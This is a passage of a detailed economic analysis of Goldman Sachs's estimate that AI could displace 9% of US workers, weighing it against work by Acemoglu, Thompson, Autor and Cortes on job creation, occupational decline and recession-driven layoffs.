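Multiplying an elasticity by 15 assumes that technology's effect on jobs grows in proportion to the productivity gain. Most of the shocks in the historical data changed productivity by a percent or two. If AI takes ten years to deliver its uplift, it will add about 1.4% a year, which is within that range, although ten such years in a row would be unusual. Briggs compares the 9% to the upheaval of the late 1990s and early 2000s, when companies were adopting computers and the internet. An uplift of 5% a year for three years would have much less precedent, so the elasticity is least reliable if the uplift comes quickly, which would also do the most harm.

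The proportion could also change during a long transition. Companies may automate the easiest jobs first, so later productivity gains would displace fewer workers. Or displaced workers may move into jobs that AI takes over next. A typist who becomes a customer service representative and loses that job too would count twice, so 15 million displacements would affect fewer than 15 million people.

Briggs also assumes that AI will displace workers at the historical rate. In July 2025 he acknowledged that the evidence is thin, because few technologies have changed the whole economy in a comparable way. He named electricity and information technology as the best comparisons. He added that his analysis left out artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, which would probably replace more labor. In one of the January scenarios AEI described,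 such an increase in displacement doubles the rise in unemployment. If the job-loss elasticity also doubled, AI would displace 15–18% of workers.

On the June Goldman Sachs podcast, MIT researcher Neil Thompson gave a reason to expect a lower rate. A spreadsheet or database does a narrow job almost perfectly, he said, so a company can build it into a process and stop thinking about it. AI can do far more kinds of work but makes mistakes, so it is easier to use as a tool for workers than as a replacement for them. This argument weakens as AI becomes more reliable.

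Companies may also adjust differently this time. In Briggs's elasticities, technology causes about three job losses for every hire that doesn't happen. But economists estimate these effects from changes that earlier data did not predict, and companies can see AI coming, so they can stop hiring early and let staff numbers fall as people resign. George Lee, co-head of the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, said in July 2025 that holding down hiring seemed less risky to chief executives than cutting experienced staff. In March 2026 Fortune quoted the bank's finding of a "nascent reluctance to hire in anticipation of potential productivity gains". Companies that discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings by 12% over the previous year, compared with 8% for all companies. If this continues, displacement could be lower than 9% and the drag from slower hiring higher than 3%,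 with more of the harm falling on people looking for their first job.

The 9% has no published margin of error. In August 2025 Goldman Sachs gave a range of 3–14% around its estimate of 6–7%. Briggs gave no such range on the June podcast, and neither Lichtenberg nor 赵 reports one from the October note. The elasticity range of 0.5–0.6 can't replace it, because that is probably the spread between Briggs's best estimates, which would leave out the uncertainty around each of them and any doubt about the 15% uplift.

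Dividing the old range by 15 gives elasticities from 0.2 to 0.93, a range about seven times as wide as 0.5–0.6. Scaling the old range in proportion to the 9% estimate would give about 4% to 19% of workers, or 7 million to 32 million people. Goldman has not published these figures, and much of the old range may have come from assumptions about individual occupations. But counting job losses instead of unemployed people doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how much work AI will be able to do or how many employers will use it to replace staff.

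## June 2026: the dispute over whether new jobs will replace the old

Briggs's 9% estimate counts only the jobs that end. On the Goldman Sachs podcast in June 2026, he argued separately for his forecast that displaced workers will find new ones. Two MIT economists also appeared on the episode. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, expects AI to cause a net loss of jobs over the next five years. Neil Thompson thinks it is too early to tell.

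### Briggs's arithmetic

Briggs said that the United States gains about 30 million jobs a year and loses about 29 million. He also said that new positions created by technology accounted for about 85% of job growth over the past 80 years. He argued that if AI makes job creation just 5% faster, there will be more than enough jobs for the workers it displaces.

Five percent of 30 million is 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million over ten years, just enough to match the number of displaced workers. Job creation would have to rise once, to 31.5 million a year, and stay there for the decade.

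Official data confirm the size of these flows. The quarterly counts in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) add up to 30.4 million jobs gained and 30.1 million lost at private employers in the year to March 2026. But the net gain was just under 300,000, well short of the million Briggs's figures imply.

Most of these gains have little to do with new technology. The bureau compares the number of jobs at each workplace from one quarter to the next, so a café that takes on a second waiter counts as gaining a job. A warehouse that adds 50 jobs in one quarter and cuts them in the next adds 50 to the annual totals for both gains and losses. Much of the churn is just businesses growing and shrinking, though Briggs took it as a sign that technology constantly creates and destroys jobs.

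The 5% is also only the increase in job creation that would be needed, and it doesn't show that the jobs will appear. If AI ends 1.5 million jobs a year on top of the usual 29 million, job losses rise by about 5%, and job creation has to rise by about as much to keep up. By Briggs's own figures, the extra jobs needed would equal one and a half times the economy's net job growth in a year, though comparing them with 30 million makes the task look easy.

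The requirement grows if AI displaces workers faster, or if new jobs also have to make up for the slower hiring that Briggs estimated in October:

| Jobs to replace | Extra jobs needed per year | Rise in job creation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million over ten years | 1.5 million | 5% |
| 15 million over ten years, plus 4.9 million from slower hiring | 2.0 million | 7% |
| 15 million over three years | 5.0 million | 17% |

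### Where the 85% comes from

The 85% figure comes from the 2023 report by Hatzius and colleagues, who derived it from research by another MIT economist, David Autor, with three co-authors. According to the report, 60% of workers were in occupations that did not exist in 1940, which implied that new occupations accounted for over 85% of employment growth since then. The report doesn't show the calculation, but a simple one gives the same answer. For every 100 Americans at work in 2018, roughly 30 were at work in 1940, so employment grew by 70. If 60 of the 100 were in new occupations, their jobs equal 86% of the growth.

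The 60% refers to job titles, which are much narrower than occupations. The US Census Bureau asks people to describe their jobs in their own words, and its staff sort the answers with an index of about 35,000 titles. When a new title turns up often enough, the bureau adds it. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions of the index and removed titles that were only rewordings of old ones. "Mental-health counselor" entered the index in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010.

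"Occupations that did not exist in 1940" is too strong, because people may have done the work before the bureau listed its title. Restaurants had sommeliers long before 2010, but too few for the bureau to list them separately.

The bureau also doesn't publish how many people hold each title, so Autor and his co-authors had to estimate it:

workers in new titles = workers in the occupation × (new titles ÷ all titles in the occupation)

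If an occupation has 200 job titles and ten of them are new, the formula counts 5% of its workers as doing new work. By this method, 74% of professionals were doing new work in 2018, compared with 46% of production workers.

The same four economists later counted workers directly, using job descriptions that people had written on confidential government surveys. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) found that 18.3% of workers in 2011–2023 had jobs with titles introduced since 1970, while the older method gives about one in three. The direct count is probably a little low, because the economists counted a job as new only if it closely matched a new title. The older method probably also works better for titles that have had decades to attract workers. Even so, the 60% is likely to be too high. Changes to the occupation codes prevent a direct count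 back to 1940, but if the true share were 40%, for example, the 85% would fall to 57%.

Hatzius and colleagues also called the new positions "technology-driven", which is only partly true. Many new job titles, such as conference planner and drama therapist, reflect changes in tastes, incomes and the population. Autor and his co-authors used a language model to sort the titles and found that only a third of workers with new titles had jobs linked to technology. Briggs could reply that technology also made people rich enough to pay for conference planners, but this indirect effect is much harder to measure.

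Finally, the Census Bureau rarely removes old titles from the index, so economists can't use it to count the kinds of work that disappeared. The 85% figure shows where people ended up working, but not whether the technologies that displaced workers also created enough jobs for them.

### Which technologies create new work, and for whom

In the 2024 paper, Autor and colleagues examined which inventions lead to new work. They compared the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with descriptions of jobs. They classified a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers perform. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine, for example, matched the work of mail handlers. If a patent resembled what an occupation produces, they classified it as augmentation, meaning it could make the workers' output better or more varied. A 1999 patent for repairing fingernails matched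 the work of nail technicians. A patent could be both or neither.

Augmentation led to new job titles and higher employment in the affected occupations, while automation reduced employment and did not lead to new titles. The economists also found signs that automation had reduced demand for workers more strongly since 1980 than before, while the benefits of augmentation had not grown. They cautioned that their measures were too rough for a firm conclusion.

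This weakens the simplest version of Briggs's argument, that new jobs will appear because they always have. Whether they do depends on how much AI improves what workers produce and how much it merely takes over their tasks. His 9% figure covers the takeover of tasks, and the size of the improvement can't be inferred from the historical record.

New work may also go to different people. Workers under 30 are the most likely to have it, those aged 55–64 are the least likely, and the likelihood rises with education. More than four in ten people in new work had production or clerical jobs in 1950, while a similar share in recent years had professional or managerial ones. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026) describes a shift in new work for people without a degree, from factory and office jobs to health and personal services, which tend to pay less.

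In March 2026, Briggs told Goldman Sachs that he expected AI to create three kinds of jobs. Some would require AI skills, some would be new specialties in fields such as healthcare, and others would arise as higher incomes let people spend more on existing services. As a precedent for the last kind, he cited a million workers in pet care, nail salons, tutoring and athletic coaching, in occupations that had emerged over the previous 30 years. Data centers had already added 216,000 construction jobs since 2022, and Evan Tylenda, another Goldman analyst, expected the power industry to need about 500,000 more workers by 2030. These examples, though not a full count, total fewer than two million jobs, so much of the 15 million still has to come from work that nobody can name yet. Tylenda also warned that displaced office workers may not suit the jobs that most need filling, such as electrician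 or home healthcare worker.

### Acemoglu's objection

Acemoglu told Goldman Sachs that no general economic law makes job creation match job destruction. The usual reason for expecting a match is that higher productivity makes people richer, so they buy more and employers need more workers. But as Autor and colleagues point out, demand for labor keeps pace with productivity only if workers' share of national income stays constant. In the United States, that share has fallen by about a tenth since the early 2000s.

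Acemoglu also relies on history but divides it into periods. From the 1950s to the early 1970s, new tasks appeared faster than automation removed old ones, and wages grew faster than productivity. Since the late 1970s, automation has mostly removed tasks faster than new ones have appeared. Workers without a college degree suffered most, and the share of men without a degree who have a job has fallen considerably.

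Goldman's own economists had published evidence for this in 2023, when Hatzius and colleagues used a study by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo to show that technology had created and removed work at about the same rate until around 1980, but had since removed it faster than it created it. They concluded that generative AI could at first reduce demand for labor. Briggs did not mention this on the podcast when he cited the 80-year average.

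Acemoglu's account is compatible with the growth in US employment since 1980, because the 2023 report measured the total wages that employers pay, not the number of jobs. If a machinist loses a job and becomes a cleaner at half the pay, total wages fall but the number of jobs stays the same. Briggs's figures of 30 million and 29 million would not reflect that drop in pay.

Acemoglu is more pessimistic than Briggs about the total number of jobs. Acemoglu expects net job losses of less than 2–4% within five years, or fewer than 3.3–6.5 million jobs at October's level of employment. Briggs's figure of 9% is higher, but it is a gross loss over ten years, and he expects no net loss in the long run.

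He expected the losses to stay limited because, in June, most large employers still lacked reliable, easy-to-use applications built on AI models. Software engineering was an exception, since the models are good at coding and programmers can check the results. He thought routine office work was most at risk, especially customer service and back-office jobs, which employ eight or nine million Americans.

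He expects larger net losses over 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing mainly in AI that replaces workers. AI that helps workers would need different investments, including high-quality data about particular fields. He sees the greatest uncertainty in whether AI will combine with robotics, because physical tasks make up about half of US work.

### Thompson on adoption and expertise

Thompson accepts that AI is improving very quickly, but he told Goldman Sachs that capability is only the first step, and that data access and cost must also be dealt with before jobs change. He expects large businesses to automate before small ones, and people to keep doing some tasks for a long time. If he is right, displacement will come more slowly than AI's abilities suggest, and new jobs will have more time to appear.

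He also disputes the idea that automating 30% of a job cuts demand for its workers by 30%. The effect depends on whether AI takes over the expert part of the job, which few people can do, or the inexpert part, which many can. Satellite navigation took over the expert part of taxi driving, so more people drove for less pay. When spell-checkers took over the inexpert part of proofreading, fewer people did the work and their pay rose.

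This distinction matters for whether displaced workers find new jobs because it affects who can enter an occupation. A displaced clerk can become a driver more easily than before, but would find it harder to become a proofreader. Thompson expects AI to make some jobs easier to enter and others harder.

Thompson's "rising tide" finding concerns how suddenly AI becomes able to do people's work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which Thompson co-wrote, compares two possibilities. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from almost always failing at a group of tasks to almost always succeeding. In a rising tide, it improves gradually at nearly everything.

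The team gave 41 AI models examples of more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET, the government database that Goldman had used to measure exposure. People with experience of each job then judged whether a manager would accept the result without changes. They rated 60% of the answers as at least good enough, and 27% as better than an average worker's. The success rate fell by only about seven percentage points when a task took a person ten times as long.

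Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% to 70%. Mertens and colleagues estimate that, if the trend continues, AI will succeed at 88–97% of the tasks by 2030.

The study covers only text-based tasks for which an earlier AI model had predicted a time saving of at least 10%. Its test results also don't account for the later steps that Thompson described. Within those limits, the finding helps Briggs's case because workers and governments can see a gradual change coming and prepare for it. But it also hurts that case, because if AI improves at almost all text-based work at once, displaced office workers will have fewer similar jobs to move into, and AI may soon be able to do some of the new jobs as well.

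Thompson does not claim to know whether job creation will keep up with job losses. He said that earlier waves of automation created plenty of new work, but that there is more reason to worry this time because AI processes information more like people do.

### Hatzius and Solomon

Hatzius, the bank's chief economist, agrees with Briggs. In a March 2026 interview, Goldman Sachs Asset Management's *Jan Hatzius* (2026), he said that AI could end one or two million US jobs a year, perhaps more, but that employers create 25 to 35 million. He did not expect a "job apocalypse". Over ten years his range would be 10 to 20 million jobs, which already included the 15 million Briggs announced in June. In the September video, Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026), he forecast little change in unemployment over ten years. That could hold even if AI displaces a great many workers,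 but it leaves open what the new jobs will pay and how many people will have stopped looking for work.

David Solomon, Goldman's chief executive, has argued that people exaggerate AI's effect on employment. The News International's *Goldman Sachs CEO says AI is changing work, not eliminating jobs* (2026) reports that he expected the bank's hiring to "contract a little" over the next three years, though its total staff would grow in 2026. The bank planned to take 2,400 to 2,500 interns in 2026, down from more than 3,000 in 2021 but close to the number before the pandemic. He was more concerned that junior bankers would learn less if AI answered every question. Solomon runs a company that advises investors in AI, and one bank's plans are weak evidence about the whole economy. Still, those plans fit the pattern in which employers respond to AI by hiring less before they cut staff.

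### Facts, definitions and speed

Briggs and Acemoglu agree on more facts than their forecasts suggest. Neither disputes that millions of jobs begin and end each year, and Goldman's report says that new work has lagged since the 1980s. The direct 2026 count suggests that Goldman's figure for the share of workers in new kinds of jobs is too high.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as replacement. If any new job counts, employment growth over the past 80 years supports Briggs, since the number of jobs has more than tripled. If the new job must be as good as the old one, or open to the same people, Acemoglu has the better evidence, at least for workers without a degree.

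The rest of the dispute is about whether job creation will pick up soon enough, which Briggs himself called the bigger question. If AI displaced 1.5 million workers a year and the matching increase in new jobs started two years late, the economy would be three million jobs short by the end of the second year, equal to 1.8% of the labor force. The shortage would stay that size until displacement slowed or job creation rose even further. Every displaced worker might eventually find a job, as Briggs expects, but the shortage could last for most of the decade.

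Economists can't predict the length of the delay from historical averages, because it depends on what companies build with AI and how quickly customers want it. They could look for the increase in the official data, where 1.5 million extra jobs a year would be about 375,000 a quarter. But quarterly job gains fell by 478,000 in early 2026, so economists would probably need several years of figures to distinguish an increase of that size from ordinary fluctuations.

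## October 2026: the tests on industries and on 25 past occupations

The 9% figure depends on the job-loss elasticity, which Briggs first estimated for the whole economy. For the October note, he estimated it again using data on separate industries, and he also studied 25 occupations that earlier technology had made largely redundant. 赵 gives the fullest public account of both tests.

### The industry model

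Data on the whole economy give researchers little to work with. Major technologies are rare, and they tend to arrive alongside other changes, as the internet arrived during a stock market boom. With data on industries, an economist can compare a printing industry that gets better machines with a hotel industry that gets none in the same year. A recession would hurt both, so it is a less likely explanation if only the printers lose jobs. Models of this kind usually have the following form:

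job loss in an industry = its normal rate + whatever affected all industries that year + (*b* × the industry's technology shock)

The number *b* is the elasticity. 赵 does not give Briggs's exact equation but says Briggs measured technology by utilization-adjusted total factor productivity (TFP). After a 1% gain in TFP, unemployment rises by 0.3–0.4 percentage points and total job loss by about 0.6 points, while job finding falls by about 0.2 points.

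These figures are almost the same as those for the whole economy. The figure of 0.6 supports the upper end of Briggs's range for job loss, which he needs to reach 9%.

The match is encouraging, but the two models are not independent, since they probably cover much the same decades and technologies. If computers displaced workers at a rate that AI will not repeat, both models will be wrong by a similar amount.

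Comparing industries also misses some of the jobs that new technology creates in other industries. When better printing machines make packaging cheaper, food companies may sell more and hire more people, but the model does not count those jobs as gains from the printing industry. This omission affects estimates of unemployment more than estimates of job loss, because job loss is a gross figure that does not subtract new jobs.

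The units may also not match. Part of the 15% uplift comes from the equipment that companies buy to go with AI, which TFP excludes. By Briggs's 2024 figures, the gain without that equipment is about 9.3%. If the industry model's 0.6 points are for each 1% gain in TFP, the estimate would be 5.6% of workers (0.6 × 9.3), or about nine million people. This is not Goldman's calculation, and Briggs may have converted the units before he compared the results. 赵 writes only of "each 1% productivity gain", which could mean the gain with or without the equipment.

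### The 25 occupations

In the other test, Briggs followed employment in each occupation for five years after new technology reduced the need for its workers. 赵 names the technology for six of them:

| Occupation | Technology |
|---|---|
| Photo processors | Digital photography |
| Proofreaders | Word processors, spelling and grammar checkers |
| File clerks | Electronic document systems |
| Meter readers | Smart meters that send readings remotely |
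| Travel agents | Online booking |
| Bank tellers | Cash machines and mobile banking |

Most of the other 19 also did clerical work. They include typists, bookkeepers, telephone operators, data entry workers, insurance underwriters, bill collectors, mail sorters, and clerks who handled orders, payrolls and shipping. A few, such as longshoremen, bookbinders and movie projectionists, did more physical work.

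On average, employment in these occupations fell by about 25% in five years, or 5.6% a year. Photo processors had the largest fall, nearly 60%, or about 17% a year, because digital cameras left most customers with no film to develop. Few of the other technologies ended demand for a service so completely. For example, people still travel and have bank accounts, and some want help from a person.

Goldman describes the sample as close to an upper limit for the jobs that AI affects most, so the 25% figure is not a forecast for every highly exposed occupation.

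The occupation test does not confirm the 9% either. Briggs had no measure of how much each technology raised productivity, at least in Zhao's account, so the occupations do not yield an elasticity. The 25% is also a net figure, while the 9% is gross. As a rough guide to scale, an occupation that kept shrinking at this pace for ten years would lose 44% of its jobs. To reach 9% of all workers this way, about a fifth of the workforce would have to be in such occupations. In 2023 Goldman thought AI would replace only 7% of jobs, and 44% of that is about 3% of the workforce. Most of the 15 million displaced workers would therefore have to come from occupations that shrink more slowly, or from ones where employers cut some workers while hiring others.

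### Separations or less hiring

Employers can shrink an occupation by cutting staff or by hiring fewer people. Briggs used the 25 occupations to find out which mattered more.

| Annual rate | Occupations where it changed as expected | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Fell in 13 of 25 | Down 0.7 points |
| Separations | Rose in 19 of 25 | Up 3.8 points |

When he considered both rates together, separations did more of the work in 17 of the 25.

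A hypothetical group of 1,000 payroll clerks shows how much difference these changes make. In a normal year, employers hire 300 clerks and 300 leave, so the total stays the same. New software then lowers the hiring rate from 30% to 29.3% and raises the separation rate from 30% to 33.8%. In the first year, employers hire 293 clerks and 338 leave. If the new rates last for five years, 794 clerks remain, a fall of 21%. The fall would be 18% if only the separation rate changed and 3% if only the hiring rate changed.

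The 21% is close to the 25% that Briggs found, so his figures are broadly consistent. They need not match exactly, because the two averages seem to cover different sets of occupations.

The example also shows how a small fall in the hiring *rate* can accompany a large fall in openings. By the end of the five years, employers hire about 233 payroll clerks a year instead of 300. Newcomers have 22% fewer openings, although the hiring rate has fallen by less than one percentage point. Nearly all of the lost openings result from the occupation being smaller. Even if separations drive the decline, as Briggs found, young people who want to enter the occupation can therefore have much poorer prospects.

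### Why Goldman watches layoffs

In all three of Briggs's analyses, technology increased job loss by more than it reduced hiring. According to 赵, job losses also tended to come first. Goldman concludes that investors should track AI-related layoffs as a frequent, early measure of displacement, because companies' hiring plans may respond too slowly. Official figures on separations and on employment by occupation would also help.

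Layoff announcements come out quickly, and companies often give a reason. In early December, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that Sarah Dong, Briggs's co-author on the earlier studies, had counted about 1,200 layoffs attributed to AI in October and 208,000 since May 2023, an average of about 5,000 a month. Fifteen million displacements spread evenly over ten years would be 125,000 a month, about 100 times the October number.

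The gap suggests that large-scale displacement had not begun, but announced layoffs are a much narrower measure than the separations in Briggs's study. Separations include resignations, which employers don't announce. A typist who expects the job to disappear may leave early for a better one, and an older bookkeeper may retire rather than learn new software. If their employers leave the posts empty, both departures help shrink the occupation without a layoff. The case for watching layoffs depends on how much of the 3.8-point rise came from layoffs and how much from resignations, which Zhao does not report.

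Small companies rarely announce layoffs, so software could replace thousands of bookkeepers in small offices without affecting the count of announced AI layoffs. Large companies may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales so that the cuts look like good planning, or they may call cuts caused by AI a reorganization to avoid bad publicity. A sharp rise in the count would be a useful warning, but a low count is weak evidence that AI is displacing few people.

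### How far the occupation study can be trusted

Briggs picked the 25 occupations because technology had reduced the need for their workers. That is a reasonable way to find out how bad a severe case can be, but it cannot show how often new technology leads to one, because the sample leaves out occupations that adopted the same computers and grew. If he chose some of the occupations partly because they had shrunk, a large average fall was almost guaranteed.

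The selection may also affect the finding on separations. An employer who needs slightly fewer clerks each year can wait for people to resign. An employer who suddenly needs half as many often can't rely on resignations, because too few clerks will leave in time and some who do will be ones the employer wanted to keep. A sample of rapid declines tends to contain more layoffs than a sample of slow ones.

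Choosing the date of each shock also takes judgment. Bank tellers are the clearest case, because Zhao lists two technologies that arrived about 40 years apart. American banks began installing cash machines around 1970, and the number of tellers kept growing for decades, partly because banks opened more branches. Mobile banking spread in the 2010s, when teller employment was falling. Starting the five years in 1970 would therefore give almost the opposite result from starting them in 2010. Even when the invention date is clear, an economist has to decide when enough companies were using the technology to start the five years.

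Other events often coincided with the new technology. Online booking took customers from travel agents around 2000, but the September 2001 attacks then reduced air travel, and airlines stopped paying agents most of their commissions. Employers moved some data entry and typesetting to countries with lower wages. Better communications made that move easier, so technology was partly responsible, though it had not removed the need for the work. Comparing each occupation with a similar one that the technology did not affect would help separate these causes, but Zhao describes no such comparison.

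Research on a broader set of jobs suggests that the other causes can be large. In *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu used a model of the labor market and estimated that automation alone accounted for a relatively small part of the decline in routine jobs and the accompanying rise in low-paid service work and joblessness. If the same is true of Briggs's occupations, technology caused much less than the full 25% fall.

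Several of the 25 occupations are also related, so they provide fewer than 25 independent tests. Bookbinders, proofreaders, typesetters and prepress technicians all depended on printing, and many of the clerks lost work to the same office computers. One unusual industry or decade could therefore affect the average considerably.

### What happened to routine jobs as a whole

The strongest evidence against Briggs's finding on separations comes from an older and much larger study. *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues, 2014) examined sales, office, construction, production and transport jobs in the United States between 1976 and 2012. The share of people aged 16 to 75 employed in these jobs peaked at 36% before 1980 and had fallen by about a quarter, to 27%, by the end of 2012.

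The four economists used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households. It covers the same addresses for four months in a row, so they could see who had found, left or changed a job since the previous month. They sorted people into ten groups, according to whether they were employed, unemployed or outside the labor force and what kind of work they did or had last done. They then calculated how likely people in each group were to move to each of the others. In simplified form:

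routine workers next month = routine workers now − those who leave + those who enter

To find out which movements mattered, they recalculated the whole period with some of the rates held at their levels from before routine jobs began to disappear. For example, if unemployed people had kept finding routine jobs at the old rates, 30.3% of the population would have held such jobs at the end of 2012, instead of 27%. The drop in those rates therefore accounts for 37% of the decline.

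| Rate held at its old level | Share of decline avoided by early 2007 | Share avoided by end of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people entering routine jobs | 17% | 37% |
| People outside the labor force entering routine jobs | 5% | 29% |
| Routine workers leaving the labor force | 12% | 0% |
| All three | 34% | 64% |

Changes in how often routine workers became unemployed had essentially no effect. In a summary for VoxEU, a website where economists present their research, the four wrote that quits and dismissals explain very little of the decline. It happened mainly because fewer people, especially those aged 16 to 34, entered routine jobs.

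### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how each study defines a separation. If a file clerk loses that job and becomes an order clerk, Briggs would presumably count a separation from one of his 25 occupations. Cortes and colleagues would count the clerk as staying in routine office work. Technology can therefore force many people out of particular occupations without raising the rate at which workers leave routine work as a whole.

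Cortes and colleagues also excluded direct moves between jobs from these calculations. Before 1994 the survey recorded many changes of occupation that had not happened, because interviewers asked about the job afresh each month and coders could classify the same answer differently. The exclusion may help explain why the three rates in the table account for only about a third of the decline before 2007. Some of the rest could come from workers moving directly from routine jobs to other kinds of work, which Briggs's method would count as separations.

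"Reduced entry" also includes people who have worked before, not just young people who never get a first job. About half of the effect of lower hiring from unemployment came from people who had worked in routine jobs and could not return to them. In the late 1970s, 23% of unemployed routine manual workers, such as machine operators, found another job of that kind each month, compared with 14% between 2009 and 2012. Briggs would count a machine operator who loses a job and never gets another as a separation, but that person also adds to the decline in entry that Cortes and colleagues measured.

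For office work, which is closest to what AI can do, the evidence for reduced entry is also more recent than the overall result suggests. Up to early 2007, lower hiring from unemployment explained only 3% of the decline in routine office and sales jobs, and people outside the labor force were entering these jobs more often than before. By the end of 2012, lower hiring from unemployment and lower entry from outside the labor force each explained more than a third of the decline. The change came after the financial crisis, when jobs of every kind were hard to find. Between the earlier expansion and 2009–2012, the monthly chance of returning to one's old kind of work fell by eight to nine percentage points for routine workers and by about three points for others. The weak economy can account for part of the fall, though routine workers did worse than others.

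Cortes and colleagues have the better evidence on how a broad class of jobs declines over decades. They chose the jobs by type of task, not by what later happened to them, and they published their method in detail. Briggs's study is more relevant to a sudden shock in a narrow occupation. AI could cause both rapid layoffs in a few jobs, such as customer service, and a slow fall in hiring across office work.

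In 2026, employers were mostly following the second pattern. The Miami Herald reported that they had stopped filling vacant posts rather than laying people off, and cited a June survey by GMAC, an association of business schools, in which one in three employers had replaced entry-level roles with AI instead of hiring. Briggs found the reverse order in the past, with job losses coming before the slowdown in hiring. AI may be affecting jobs differently from earlier technologies, or employers may be postponing layoffs. Until that is clear, tracking AI's effect on jobs requires counting entry-level hires as well as layoffs.

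## October 2026: routine jobs and why layoffs may wait for a recession

Briggs thinks employers will cut more jobs once the economy weakens. In the October note, quoted by Lichtenberg, he wrote that companies in the past tended to "automate work and shed labor costs when the economy starts to slow". If they treat AI the same way, low layoffs in a good year are a poor guide to layoffs in a downturn. Briggs supports this with a chart of routine jobs and two measurements of how recessions change the effect of technology.

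### Routine jobs and the chart

A routine job consists mostly of tasks that follow set rules. The group in Briggs's chart includes clerks, secretaries, factory machine operators and mechanics. Economists usually assign whole categories of occupations to the group and do not look at what each worker does. Murat Tasci, an economist at the bank JPMorgan, uses a common version with four categories, according to Ma (2025), in *This unprecedented shift in unemployment suggests AI could strand white-collar knowledge workers*:

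| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Sales and office jobs | Scientists, engineers, designers, lawyers |
| **Manual** | Construction, maintenance, production, transportation | Healthcare support, personal care, food preparation |

The division of jobs into routine and non-routine is rough. For example, it classes a mechanic's job as routine even if the mechanic traces unusual faults, and a cook's job as non-routine even if the cook makes the same burger all day.

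Briggs's chart shows that the share of Americans in routine jobs is stable while the economy grows, drops around the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and does not recover afterwards. The number of routine jobs had also not returned to its peak before the 2008 financial crisis by August 2025, according to Tasci.

Lichtenberg does not say whether the chart shows routine jobs as a share of the population or of workers. Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues used the population. On that measure, the share for almost any kind of job falls in a recession because fewer people work, and routine jobs stand out only because their share stays down afterward. If Briggs used a share of workers, each drop means that routine jobs shrank faster than other jobs, which is stronger evidence that recessions hit them in particular.

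### Two measurements

Briggs first returned to his industry model, in which a 1% productivity gain normally raises unemployment by 0.3–0.4 percentage points. When the overall unemployment rate is rising, the effect is 0.1–0.2 points larger, for a total of 0.4–0.6 points.

赵 also re-examined the 25 occupations that earlier technology had disrupted. He reports that they lost a further 4% of their jobs over five years for each additional percentage point on the national unemployment rate.

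Suppose one of these occupations has 100,000 workers when the new technology arrives. If it shrinks by the average of 25%, it has 75,000 workers five years later. If national unemployment also rises by two points, from October's 4.2% to 6.2%, the occupation loses another 8,000 workers, leaving 67,000. A five-point rise, like the one from 5% to 10% after 2007, would leave 55,000. The example probably overstates the losses, because some of the 25 occupations went through a recession during their five years, so the 25% average already includes some recession losses.

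Some of the extra 4% also has nothing to do with technology. When unemployment rises by one point and the labor force stays the same, total employment falls by about 1%, so the average occupation would see a quarter of the effect. The rest could be due to automation, or these occupations could be ones that always lose a larger share of their jobs in a recession.

The industry measurement has a different weakness, because it uses the number of workers unemployed at a given time, which grows when job searches take longer. If the average search lengthens from four months to six in a recession, the same number of displaced workers raises unemployment by 50% more, about as large an increase as Briggs found. Measuring job losses would avoid this problem, but the press accounts include no such figures for times of rising unemployment.

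Taken at face value, the industry result is also fairly small. If AI adds 1.5% a year to productivity, a downturn would raise its effect on unemployment by 0.15–0.3 points, or roughly 260,000 to 510,000 people. The recession after 2007 added millions to the number of unemployed. AI would make a large difference only if companies also adopted it faster. If they made three years of productivity gains in one year of recession, for example, unemployment would rise by 1.8–2.7 points (4.5 × 0.4 to 4.5 × 0.6). Briggs does expect automation to speed up in a downturn, but the industry result measures only the effect of each 1% gain, not how many such gains a recession brings.

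### The October 2025 note on "jobless growth"

Two other Goldman economists, David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei, had made the same argument a year earlier. Their note of 13 October 2025 was mainly about a healthy economy in which output was growing well but employment was not. They expected this "jobless growth" to continue to some degree, with most growth coming from productivity (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Goldman economists on the Gen Z hiring nightmare*). AI was only one cause. An aging population and lower immigration were also limiting the supply of workers, so employment would have grown slowly even without new technology.

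Mericle and Mei then warned that the full effect of AI on jobs might not become apparent until a recession. They pointed to the recovery after the 2001 recession, when productivity kept rising quickly and output recovered before employment. They wrote that a leading explanation is that companies use recessions to reorganize and lay off workers in their less productive areas. They thought this especially likely after a productivity boom, when companies may have hired too many people.

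Companies may enter the next recession with fewer surplus workers to let go. They hired heavily in 2021 and 2022 but then hired cautiously for several years, and by the autumn of 2025 employment outside health care was shrinking.

Lichtenberg stresses that two separate teams at the bank reached the same conclusion. Their agreement adds little evidence because both teams drew on the same few US recessions. Mericle and Mei also cited the global economics team, which Briggs co-leads, to explain why they doubted predictions of very high unemployment.

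### The research behind the argument

The idea goes back to a 2012 paper by Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, "The Trend is the Cycle", which connected *job polarization* with *jobless recoveries*. Economists had mostly studied the two separately. Job polarization is the shift of employment away from middle-skill jobs, most of them routine, and toward high-skill and low-skill ones. In a jobless recovery, output grows again after a recession but employment lags for years. Axios' *The next jobs downturn could mean an AI-induced purge of millions* (2025) lists the recoveries from the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2008 as examples.

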